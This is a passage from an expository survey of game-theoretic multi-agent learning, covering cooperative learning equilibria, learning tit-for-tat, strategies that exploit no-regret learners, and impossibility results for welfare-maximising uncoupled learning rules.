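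MaxBid needs far less information than perfect monitoring provides, but it works in only one kind of game and does little to improve the buyers' welfare. Buyers with valuations of 7 and 5 could average payoffs of 3 and 2 if both kept bidding 1.

### Taking turns in symmetric games

*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to stochastic games that the players restart repeatedly. It considers symmetric games, in which players who swap strategies also swap their average returns. The agents learn the joint plan with the highest total reward and take turns in its roles. In one version of the dilemma, a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets −3, so the total is highest when exactly one player defects. By alternating, the players average 3.5 each. Taking turns replaces side payments, and in a symmetric game it always gives the players equal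 shares.

Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL) uses Q-learning to estimate three kinds of value: what the players earn by cooperating, what each could gain by defecting from the joint plan, and what each would earn while the others punish it. If V_c, V_d and V_r are a player's returns from cooperating, defecting and suffering punishment, the others punish a defection for

K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r) games, rounded up.

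In the ordinary dilemma, K is (0 + 1)/(−1 + 2) = 1. One game of punishment exactly cancels the gain from defecting, since a player that gets 0 and then −2 averages −1, the same as by cooperating. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more game of punishment made FCL much harder to exploit in practice. In rock-paper-scissors, punishment can't push a player below its cooperative payoff, so K is infinite and FCL keeps playing at random.

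A learner must also explore, and exploration can look like defection. FCL agents share the seed of a random number generator, so they all know when to explore. The method also requires that every player sees all actions and rewards, and that only one player deviates at a time.

Jacq and colleagues state a theorem that FCL is a learning equilibrium for all repeated symmetric games, counting only the returns after some initial period. The proof is weak where a deviator stops visiting part of the game, which prevents the other players from learning about that part. The proof assumes the others then keep to the same states and actions as the deviator, but nothing in the algorithm makes them do so. For asymmetric games, the paper cites a result that some classes of congestion games, in which players compete for shared resources, have no learning equilibrium.

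The experiments covered four matrix games, including Chicken, and four grid games. Over 20 runs, neither a Q-learner nor a policy-gradient learner scored more against FCL than a second FCL agent did. In a three-player game, agents could share a cake for a third each or try to grab half, and a Q-learner learned to share with two FCL agents. However, the Q-learners and policy-gradient learners were ordinary selfish learners that were not designed to find weaknesses in FCL.

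### Learning tit-for-tat

*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, draft, June 2020) presents a learning rule that doesn't require symmetry. The rule divides play into blocks. In each block, the agent first improves its estimate of the policies that maximise an agreed welfare function and then plays its part in them. If the partner departs from this procedure, the agent spends the next block learning and playing a policy that minimises the partner's reward, and then cooperates again.

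Clifton and Riché prove that two agents using this rule form a learning equilibrium and converge to policies that at least locally maximize welfare. The proof assumes that each agent can check whether its partner's actions follow the procedure, that agents learn the cooperative and punishing policies fast enough, and that punishment leaves the partner worse off than cooperation. It also assumes that early events have no lasting effect on the game, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Clifton and Riché call this last assumption unrealistic and perhaps the greatest obstacle to applying their framework to real agents.

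Learning tit-for-tat, or L-TFT, is the practical version. The agent sees its partner's actions and rewards but not its policy, so it has to infer whether the partner is learning to cooperate. A single defection proves little, because a cooperative learner sometimes defects while exploring. In the later paper, the agent trains one network on the sum of both players' rewards, for cooperating, and another on the negative of the partner's reward, for punishing. It also keeps two explanations of the partner's recent actions:

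- The partner is learning to maximise the sum of rewards and exploring at some unknown rate, which the agent estimates.
- The partner is following some other rule, which the agent represents with a flexible model fitted to the partner's actions.

The agent measures how much better or worse the cooperative explanation fits, and repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the recent data. With a cutoff of q = 0.95, it punishes only if the cooperative explanation fits worse in about 95% of the resamples. With q = 0.55, just over half is enough. Punishment lasts one episode of 20 steps. To prevent feuds like those between two tit-for-tat players, the punisher announces what it is doing, and its partner doesn't retaliate.

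Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter to attack this test. It runs the test on its own behaviour, acts selfishly when it expects to escape detection, and cooperates otherwise.

The main experiments used q = 0.95 and ten replicates in both the repeated dilemma and the Coin Game. Pairs of L-TFT agents converged to the highest total payoff. The exploiter had access to the cutoff but also ended up cooperating with L-TFT, which suggests it learned that defecting would bring punishment. L-TFT also punished an ordinary selfish learner effectively but earned little in the process, as is normal when the other player ignores a threat.

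Developers wouldn't normally know each other's cutoffs, so Clifton and Riché treated the choice of cutoff as a learning game. The table shows some of the average rewards per step, with the row player's reward first. Each average covers 4,000 steps of the dilemma, again over ten replicates. The exploiter in the last column assumes that its partner's cutoff is 0.95.

| | L-TFT, 0.55 | L-TFT, 0.75 | L-TFT, 0.95 | Exploiter, 0.95 |
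|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L-TFT, 0.55** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.97, −1.48 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **L-TFT, 0.75** | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| **L-TFT, 0.95** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.12, −1.10 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Over 4,000 steps, two agents with the cautious cutoff of 0.95 earn −1.11 each, but either developer could raise its payoff to −0.98 by switching to the exploiter, so this pair isn't a learning equilibrium. A cutoff of 0.55 limits the exploiter to −1.81, but two agents with that cutoff lose reward by punishing each other over false alarms.

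In the equilibrium that Clifton and Riché calculate, both players randomise. The row player mostly uses 0.95 and sometimes 0.55, while the column player mostly uses 0.55 and sometimes the exploiter. They average −1.23 and −1.08 respectively. The exact probabilities mean little, because the standard errors are as high as 0.1 and several of the column player's options are almost equally good.

By the end of play, every L-TFT agent was cooperating with its partner, whether that partner was another L-TFT agent or an exploiting one, and earning about −1. If the payoff is the long-run average, as in the formal definition, the early losses don't affect it, and none of these partners gains by exploiting L-TFT.

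That evidence covers a handful of rules. The theorem in the June draft requires agents that can check their partner's learning directly, so it doesn't apply to L-TFT, whose agents have to infer it. Clifton and Riché therefore say L-TFT only approximates a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium. Inference can also fail when both partners cooperate. In the Coin Game, several paths to a coin are often equally short, and a partner that takes an unexpected one can look like a defector. The agents therefore treat actions with nearly equal estimated values as equivalent when they run the test. Clifton and Riché report that the earlier version needed a fair amount of tuning to give the desired results.

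L-TFT agents can also be exploited through the announcements of punishment. As the algorithm is written, an L-TFT agent doesn't punish a partner that is announcing punishment, and leaves that partner's actions out of its test. A partner that could fake the announcement could therefore defect in every round without being punished. Even honest announcements may favour the agent that is quicker to punish. In the table, an agent with a cutoff of 0.55 earns −0.97 against one with a cutoff of 0.75, which earns −1.48.

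## How much can a strategic player take from a no-regret learner?

Experiments like those with L-TFT can cover only a few opponents, so researchers in online learning look for guarantees that hold against every opponent. The usual guarantee is low regret, meaning that no simple alternative would have done much better against the moves the others actually made. Many widely used learning rules have this guarantee. But a player who knows that its opponent follows such a rule can often benefit from this through its own actions alone.

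### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a learner picks action bₜ in round t, and let uₜ(b) be the payoff that action b would have earned in that round, given what the others did. After T rounds, the learner's external regret is

max over b of Σₜ [uₜ(b) − uₜ(bₜ)].

This is how much more the best single action would have earned. Swap regret compares the learner's choices with a larger set of alternatives. Let π be a function that assigns a replacement to each action. For instance, π might replace every Right with Middle and leave the other choices alone. Swap regret is

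max over π of Σₜ [uₜ(π(bₜ)) − uₜ(bₜ)].

A no-regret learner is one whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T against any opponent. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same condition for swap regret, which is never smaller than external regret.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several learning rules, including multiplicative weights. After each round, this rule raises each action's weight according to what that action would have earned, and it picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and a suitable learning rate, its expected average regret over T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T). For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is less than 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

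When all players are no-regret learners, the frequencies of joint outcomes approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A distribution over outcomes belongs to this set if no player would gain by always playing a single action while the others' play stayed the same. If all players are no-swap-regret learners, the frequencies approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by replacing every use of one action with another.

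A traffic light in Chicken can produce a correlated equilibrium. It randomly selects one of three equally likely outcomes, in which both drivers swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves, and shows each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve. A driver told to swerve expects 2 from either action, so neither gains by disobeying. Each driver's expected payoff is 8/3, and no correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total.

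### No regret means defection

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma used so far, defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A learner's regret for not having always defected therefore equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated, and if its average regret goes to zero, so does its rate of cooperation.

The guarantee thus rules out lasting cooperation, even against tit-for-tat, where a no-regret learner averages about −2 although steady cooperation would have given it −1. The regret formula holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it ignores the cooperation that tit-for-tat would have returned. In simulations from *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024), pairs of multiplicative-weights learners turned to defection within 100 rounds. They averaged 0.11 each in a dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player 0.9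 and mutual defection 0.1.

LOLA and its successors could get naive learners to cooperate because those learners were choosing policies for a whole repeated game, where payoffs depend on how the opponent reacts. But gradient steps on these policies have no general regret guarantee. A learner with no regret over policies would average at least −2 in the long run, because it could have guaranteed itself that much by always defecting, but the naive partners of M-FOS and SHAPER earned less.

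### Leading a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a player can earn if it knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value V, the most a leader can earn per round by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, to which the follower best-responds. They prove that the player can earn an average as close to V as it likes against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

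The leader repeats its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's strict best response. Each round in which the learner plays anything else adds to its regret, so such rounds must become rare.

In Chicken, if a leader always goes straight, a no-regret learner comes to swerve. The leader then gets 4 and the learner 1, for a total of 5, compared with 6 if both swerved and got 3 each. But two no-regret learners could not keep up mutual swerving either, because each would regret not going straight. Their average total can be anywhere from 10/3, with crashes in a third of all rounds, to 16/3, the total with the traffic light. A leader may therefore raise or lower welfare compared with a pair of learners.

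In other games the same kind of leadership clearly helps. Suppose a seller chooses the quality of a product and a customer decides whether to buy it without seeing the quality first. The seller's payoff comes first:

| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Low quality earns the seller 1 point more whether or not the customer buys. If both players are no-regret learners, the seller ends up supplying low quality, the customer stops buying, and both get 0. A seller that always supplies high quality teaches the customer to buy, so the seller gets 2 and the customer gets 1. The seller can do even better by supplying high quality only slightly more than half the time. The customer then gains just enough to keep buying, and the seller averages almost 2.5. Their combined payoff is far higher than with two learners,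 but nearly all of the gain goes to the seller.

### Taking more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues also prove that a leader cannot average more than V against a no-swap-regret learner. If the rounds are grouped by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to a best reply to the leader's average behaviour in that group, or the learner would have large swap regret. The leader therefore earns no more in any group than it could by committing to that average behaviour.

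The same limit holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions. Such a learner can only replace one action with the other, and low external regret rules out a large gain from doing so in either direction. The leader therefore cannot earn more than V in Chicken or the seller's game, whatever strategy it uses.

With three actions, many common learners are open to further exploitation. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below that of another. Multiplicative weights is one of them. In the game below, the optimizer, as they call the strategic player, chooses the row:

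| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. To earn 2 it needs the learner to choose Right when it plays Bottom, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. Against a mean-based learner, it can exploit the order of play instead. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far:

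| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer's payoff per round | Totals at the end for Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

Middle is the best reply throughout the second half, but the learner avoids it because it did badly in the first half. The optimizer averages 0.9 per round. The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned the learner 1 more in each round where it chose Right.

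This strategy doesn't lower welfare relative to the Stackelberg outcome, where the optimizer plays each row half the time, the learner chooses Right, and both players average 0. The exploited learner still averages 0, while the optimizer earns more.

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, calculate the most that an optimizer can earn against any no-regret learner by finding the best distribution of outcomes for the optimizer that leaves the learner without external regret. In the game above, this limit is about 1.05 per round. They prove that for every game, some no-regret learner allows the optimizer to reach the limit, but they designed that learner specifically to do so. In some games, the optimizer cannot earn more than V against any mean-based learner, even though the limit is higher.

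These guarantees need adjusting when there are several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners cycle through three outcomes and leave the leader with an average payoff of −1/3, although it would get 0 in every Nash equilibrium the two could play. The leader can secure only what its best commitment would earn if the learners replied with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it.

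### How hard is it to find the right strategy?

If the optimizer knows both players' payoffs, it can compute its Stackelberg strategy efficiently by solving one small optimization problem for each of the learner's actions. Finding the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner is much harder. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence whose average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. This holds even if the optimizer knows the learning rule exactly and may randomise in every round.

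The proof builds a game from a hard problem about networks, which is to find a large set of points with no links between them. The optimizer uses early rounds to "activate" points and later collects rewards from them, but if it activates linked points, the learner moves to actions that limit the reward. A strategy that earned nearly the maximum would therefore reveal a large set of unlinked points. Zero-sum games don't have this difficulty. In them, an optimizer that best-responds to the learner's current probabilities earns a total within the learner's regret of the best possible.

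A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover the learner's best replies by trial. Brown and colleagues show that the time this takes depends on how much earlier play affects the learner's choices. Online gradient descent, the no-regret version of naive learning, adapts quickly to recent play, so each trial can be short. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play, so the leader may have to play a new strategy long enough to outweigh all earlier rounds before the learner responds to it. Each trial can then take several times as long as the last. In one family of games, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. Low swap regret therefore limits how much a leader can take, but it can also let the leader get that amount in fewer rounds.

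Work from 2025 and 2026 looks more closely at what the leader has to know. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the leader uses, some no-regret learner keeps the leader's payoff below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. Brown and colleagues reach a more favourable result, apparently because their learners must keep regret low throughout the game, not just over the whole game.

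The leader can succeed if it knows more about the learning rule. If the learner has two actions and always moves towards the better reply to the last round, each move shows which action it prefers, and the leader can find the point where this preference switches by repeatedly halving the range. If the leader knows which type of gradient rule the learner follows and its step sizes, it can play each of its own actions in turn and work out the learner's payoffs from the updates. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues then have the leader commit to a slightly cautious version of its Stackelberg strategy to allow for errors in its estimates.

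Finding a good commitment can take a long time even when the strategic player knows the learning rule. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) considers fictitious play, in which the learner best-responds to the average of all past play. For some games with unknown payoffs, the expected time to find even a locally optimal commitment grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies strategic players that receive advice about the learner's algorithm.

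### Learning speed as a commitment

Regret guarantees apply to the long run, but players also care about what they earn before then. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose pricing algorithms play a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means setting a high price. Both algorithms are naive learners and always end up at the low price. The firms choose only how fast their algorithms learn, and each wants to maximise its discounted profit.

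The best learning speed depends on how much a firm gains from charging the low price when its rival's price is high, and how much it gains when its rival's price is low. If the first gain is at least as large as the second, as in the dilemma used so far, each firm always wants to learn faster than it does, so there is no equilibrium unless something limits the speed.

If a firm gains more from charging a low price when its rival's price is also low, cutting its own price quickly makes the rival cut faster too. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, under further conditions on the payoffs and starting prices, both firms choose to learn slowly in equilibrium, and more patient firms learn even more slowly. In their example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and loses 1 if both are low, while a firm that undercuts alone earns 9 and the other loses 3. With a 90% starting chance of a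 high price and a discount rate of 1, the firms settle on a learning rate of about 0.48. Prices fall more slowly as a result, which raises the firms' profits but makes their customers pay more.

These algorithms have no shaping term, but they involve the same cross effect as LOLA. In a single round, LOLA's shaping term favours cooperation when one player's cooperation makes defection less tempting to the other. Slow learning can benefit a firm under the same condition. LOLA applies the effect at every step, whereas a firm here applies it once, when it chooses its learning rate.

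Xu and colleagues found that learning speed can matter more than the type of regret guarantee. Their no-swap-regret learner runs a separate ordinary learner for each action, and these learn more slowly because they share the feedback. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, it averaged 0.36, while a multiplicative-weights learner averaged 0.70. The gap almost vanished when they raised the slower learner's learning rate to compensate. But in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the slower learner earned more than the faster one against either type of opponent.

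### When would a player choose to be the learner?

Brown and colleagues apply the test of a learning equilibrium to pairs of no-swap-regret learners. Either player could switch to leading and earn its Stackelberg value. Such a pair is therefore stable only if its average play already gives both players their Stackelberg values, apart from losses that become negligible over time. The games from earlier sections show three different results:

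| Game | Each player's Stackelberg value | Are two no-swap-regret learners stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round prisoner's dilemma | −2 | Always, but both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | Only if they learn to hunt stag |
| Chicken | 4 | Never, because they can't both get 4 |

In almost every game without a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions, at least one of the learners would gain by switching from learning to leading. Zero-sum games are an exception because leading gives no advantage there. Brown and colleagues also find games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret learner can replace its own no-swap-regret rule with an ordinary no-regret one without doing worse, and may do better.

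Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves a more general result about uncoupled rules, which may use the player's own payoffs and everyone's past actions but not the other players' payoffs. Suppose both players follow an uncoupled rule that leads to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game in every finite game that has one in fixed actions. If players judge rules by their long-run payoffs averaged over all games, at least one of them would gain by switching to another rule, so the original rule is not a learning equilibrium.

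The proof needs only two small games. Two firms choose how much to produce, and only firm 1's payoffs differ between the games:

| Output of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 2's payoff in both games | Firm 1's payoff in game A | Firm 1's payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, small | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Normal, normal | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Large, small | 7 | 17 | 15 |
| Large, normal | 6 | 14 | 9 |

In game A, firm 1 does better with a large output whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2's best reply is a small output. In the only equilibrium, firm 1 gets 17 and firm 2 gets 7. In game B, firm 1 does better with a normal output, firm 2 replies with a normal output too, and each firm gets 13.

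Now suppose firm 1 plays game B exactly as it would play game A. Firm 2's payoffs are the same in both games and its learning rule doesn't use firm 1's payoffs, so it learns to produce the small output, as it would in game A. Firm 1 gets 15 instead of 13, firm 2 gets 7 instead of 13, and the total falls from 26 to 22. The argument still holds if the payoffs change slightly, so the gain occurs in enough games to raise firm 1's average.

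Schipper shows that a teacher can use this trick to secure at least its Stackelberg payoff from a fixed action in almost every two-player game with a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions. The result also holds for learning rules that reach only correlated equilibria, and for players who discount the future if they are patient enough. The teacher doesn't need to know the learner's payoffs in advance if the learner's rule depends only on a limited number of recent rounds. A teacher with a longer memory than the learner's can pretend to have one set of payoffs after another, see where play settles each time, and then keep up the pretence that earns it the most.

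In some simple classes of games, a strategic player gains nothing by teaching the learner. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma, because each player can find its equilibrium action from its own payoffs alone. It is also true of games like the Stag Hunt, where one outcome is best for everyone, if the learning rule reliably finds that outcome.

Opponent shapers such as LOLA use this kind of teaching to steer naive learners, whose update rule is uncoupled because each learner's gradient uses only its own payoffs. An extortioner also teaches naive learners, but with a fixed policy for the repeated game.

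The theorem doesn't cover rules that use the other player's payoffs or aim for equilibria of the repeated game. Brafman and Tennenholtz's rules and L-TFT do both, but they must observe the other player's payoffs.

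## Can one rule guarantee the highest welfare and still be incentive-compatible?

Efficient learning equilibria can do both, but the players must see each other's actions and payoffs, and some games also require side payments. In many systems, players have far less information. In a wind farm, each turbine slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it, and engineers don't understand these effects well enough to calculate the best settings for the whole farm. A turbine may have access only to its own settings and power output. Learning rules that use only the player's own past actions and payoffs are called completely uncoupled. Some of these rules lead players to the highest total payoff, but only if everyone follows them.

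### A rule based on moods

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, propose a rule of this kind for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and has a mood, either content or discontent. The rule has two settings: a small number ε and a constant c that is at least the number of players n. In each round:

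- A content player repeats its benchmark action, but with probability εᶜ it experiments with a different one.
- A discontent player picks an action at random.
- If a content player repeats its benchmark action and gets its benchmark payoff again, nothing changes.
- In every other case, the player's latest action and payoff become its new benchmarks. If the payoff is u, the player is then content with probability ε¹⁻ᵘ and discontent otherwise.

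Players are therefore more likely to accept higher payoffs. Shah and Marden use a single-round prisoner's dilemma that shows how this favours a high total. The last column gives the probability that two discontent players both accept an outcome after reaching it, with ε = 0.01:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Probability that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
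| One defects | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 |
| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0006 |

Multiplying the acceptance probabilities of all n players gives εⁿ⁻ᵂ, where W is the sum of their payoffs. The players are most likely to settle on the outcome with the highest W, even though none of them learns its value.

Once everyone is content, only an experiment can disturb them, and experiments are equally rare at every outcome. The time players spend at an outcome therefore depends mainly on how easily they settle there. Because c is at least n, experiments are also rare enough that players spend little time discontent.

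For this to work, discontent has to spread. Suppose both players are cooperating and one tries defecting. The defector gets 0.8 and may well accept that payoff. But the other player's payoff falls to 0, so that player almost certainly becomes discontent and starts acting at random, which soon changes the defector's payoff too.

The rule's guarantee therefore covers only interdependent games, where any group that doesn't include all the players can change the payoff of someone outside it, whatever everyone is doing. Marden and colleagues give an example of how the rule can fail in other games. Player 1 gets 0.5 from its first action and 0.25 from its second, whatever player 2 does. The highest total is 1, which requires player 1 to take its second action so that player 2 can get 0.75. But player 2 can't unsettle player 1, so the players can keep returning to an outcome that gives 0.5 to player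 1 and 0.25 to player 2.

Marden and colleagues proved that in every finite interdependent game, the stochastically stable states are exactly those in which everyone is content with an outcome that has the highest total payoff. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the players spend in it does not shrink to zero as ε approaches zero. The outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the dilemma it is mutual cooperation, although either player could gain in the next round by defecting. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the result to payoffs with random disturbances.

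The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. At ε = 0.01, two discontent players are only 2.5 times as likely to accept the outcome when both cooperate as when one defects. Raising that ratio to 100 requires ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Discontent players would then need billions of rounds to settle, and with c = 2, a content player would experiment about once in 10²⁰ rounds.

### When one player departs from the rule

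Shah and Marden examine what happens when a single player deviates from the rule. If that player acts at random, the other players' payoffs keep changing, so those players stay discontent and all outcomes are visited equally often.

A player who always takes the same action can also lower welfare, even if the action is the right one. When player 1 always cooperates in the dilemma, player 2 gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting, so it settles on defecting. In one three-player game, the highest total payoff is 1, with individual payoffs of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. If player 3 never changes its action, player 2 can no longer affect player 1's payoff. Player 1 then switches actions to raise its own payoff from 0 to 0.1, and the total falls to 0.2.

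No other completely uncoupled rule can avoid this problem. Shah and Marden change the three-player game so that player 2 gets 0 instead of 0.9 at the original best outcome. Player 1 should switch actions in the new game but not in the original. But with player 3's action fixed, player 1 sees the same payoffs in both games, so it can't tell which one it is playing. They prove a similar result for a player who acts at random, but this is nearly true by definition, since the players can't settle on any outcome if one of them keeps changing its action.

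A self-interested player can also steer the result. Shah and Marden add a parameter b to the rule, so that a player accepts payoff u with probability ε to the power b(1 − u). A player with a higher b is harder to satisfy. If one player uses b′ and everyone else uses b, the group ends up maximising a total in which that player's payoff has weight b′/b. Suppose player 1 uses b′ = 1 and player 2 uses b = ½. Player 1's payoff then counts double, so mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. The outcome where only player 1 defects scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the players settle on it.

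The rule doesn't allow values of b above 1, so this approach fails if player 2 already uses b = 1. Always defecting fails too, because player 2 then settles on defecting and both get 0.2. But Shah and Marden construct another rule that always leads to the deviant's favourite outcome. Under this rule, the deviant never experiments while content, but it spontaneously becomes discontent, much more often when its payoff is below its maximum. With the functions in their example and ε = 0.01, it abandons mutual cooperation about one round in three, but its favourite outcome only about once in 840 rounds. The other players must keep resettling until they reach an outcome that the deviant will keep. To choose suitable functions, the deviant has to know its highest possible payoff and roughly how far apart its payoffs are.

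### The impossibility theorem

These tricks work against one particular rule. Shah and Marden also prove that no completely uncoupled rule can do both of the following in every finite interdependent game:

- lead players only to outcomes with the highest total payoff when everyone follows it;
- leave no player able to raise its long-run payoff by switching alone to another completely uncoupled rule.

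The proof takes any rule that meets the first condition and shows that it fails the second. Suppose player 1 follows the rule but replaces each payoff it receives with a distorted number. It treats 0 as 0, 0.2 as 0.01, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.8 as 0.9. The distorted numbers keep the same order, and different payoffs remain different, so the game they describe is still interdependent. Both players then behave exactly as they would if these were player 1's real payoffs. By the first condition, they end up at the outcome with the highest apparent total:

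| Player 1 | Player 2 | Real payoffs | Real total | Player 1's distorted payoff | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Player 1 gets 0.8 instead of the 0.5 it would have got by using its real payoffs. Player 2's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0, so the real total falls from 1 to 0.8.

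If both players distort their payoffs in this way, the two outcomes with a single defector tie for the highest apparent total. If each is equally likely, the players average 0.4. Distorting is therefore better for a player whatever the other does, since it yields 0.8 instead of 0.5 if the other is honest and 0.4 instead of 0 if the other distorts. But both players do worse when both distort than when neither does, so the choice of whether to follow the rule honestly is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

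The theorem requires only one game in which someone gains by deviating, and the deviating player has to know enough about that game to choose a suitable distortion. The same distortion can hurt the player in another game. If the players had to choose between payoffs of (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.5), with player 1's payoff listed first, player 1 would get 0 instead of 0.5 by distorting its payoffs. Schipper's theorem, which averages payoffs over all games, comes closer to showing that a player would gain without such knowledge.

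### Why punishment can work when payoffs are visible

Shah and Marden's theorem doesn't rule out Brafman and Tennenholtz's welfare-maximising rules, because those rules use both players' payoffs. If player 2 could see player 1's payoff, player 1 couldn't pretend that a payoff of 0.5 was 0.02. The players also see each other's actions, so they know when to punish.

In the dilemma above, a player 2 that cooperates and gets 0 could work out that player 1 has defected, but it can't tell from actions alone whether player 1 is cheating or really has payoffs of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. If those payoffs are real, the highest total requires player 1 to defect and player 2 to keep cooperating. A rule that made player 2 punish a cheat would also make it punish an honest player with those payoffs, and the two would then miss the highest total.

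If player 1's payoffs really were 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9, player 2 would get 0 at the outcome with the highest total, although it could secure 0.2 by always defecting. Player 2 would therefore have a reason to abandon any rule that led to that outcome, even with perfect monitoring, unless player 1 gave it a side payment.

When payoffs are hidden, a player can gain by misrepresenting them, even where nobody needs compensation. In the asymmetric concert game, Bach gives the players 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Either concert gives both players more than they could secure alone. A rule that maximises the total picks Bach. But if player 2 acts as though its payoff from Stravinsky were 3.5 instead of 2, Stravinsky's total appears to be 5.5, against 5 for Bach. The rule then picks Stravinsky, and player 2 gets 2 instead of 1. Player 1 could detect this only if it saw player 2's real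 payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that without this information, a welfare-maximising efficient learning equilibrium doesn't always exist, even with side payments.

### How quickly can no-regret learners reach high welfare?

Players who know the whole game can still face a computational problem. No-regret learners approach coarse correlated equilibria, some of which have a much higher total payoff than others. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) studies how many rounds two such learners need to get close to the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

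The players randomise independently in each round, so their average play after T rounds is a mixture of T pairs of independent strategies. If each player has n actions, n such pairs are enough to represent any distribution over outcomes, because each of player 1's actions can be paired with the mix of player 2's actions that accompanies it. An efficient algorithm can find the best coarse correlated equilibrium, so n rounds are enough in principle to reach it.

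Anagnostides and colleagues prove that doing the same with substantially fewer rounds is NP-hard. If the number of rounds is n raised to any fixed power below 1, and the permitted errors shrink as n grows, then no efficient algorithm can always find an equilibrium of this kind that is close to the best, unless P = NP. The proof adapts a construction based on the hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The result holds even if the players can coordinate fully, and also when welfare means the payoff of the worst-off player. Larger permitted errors make the problem easier, but under a standard conjecture about hidden groups in random networks, it still takes more than polynomial time when the number of rounds is small.

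This barrier is low in small games, since a player needs n rounds just to try each of its n actions once. It is more serious when each action is a complete strategy for a long game, because n can then be enormous. Anagnostides and colleagues note that in games described more compactly than by a full payoff table, finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare is typically NP-hard even without a limit on the number of rounds.

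### Choosing among equilibria

Shah and Marden suggest that communication might make welfare-maximising rules more robust. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) gives a rule in which players exchange simple messages and aim for the best approximate equilibrium instead of the best outcome overall.

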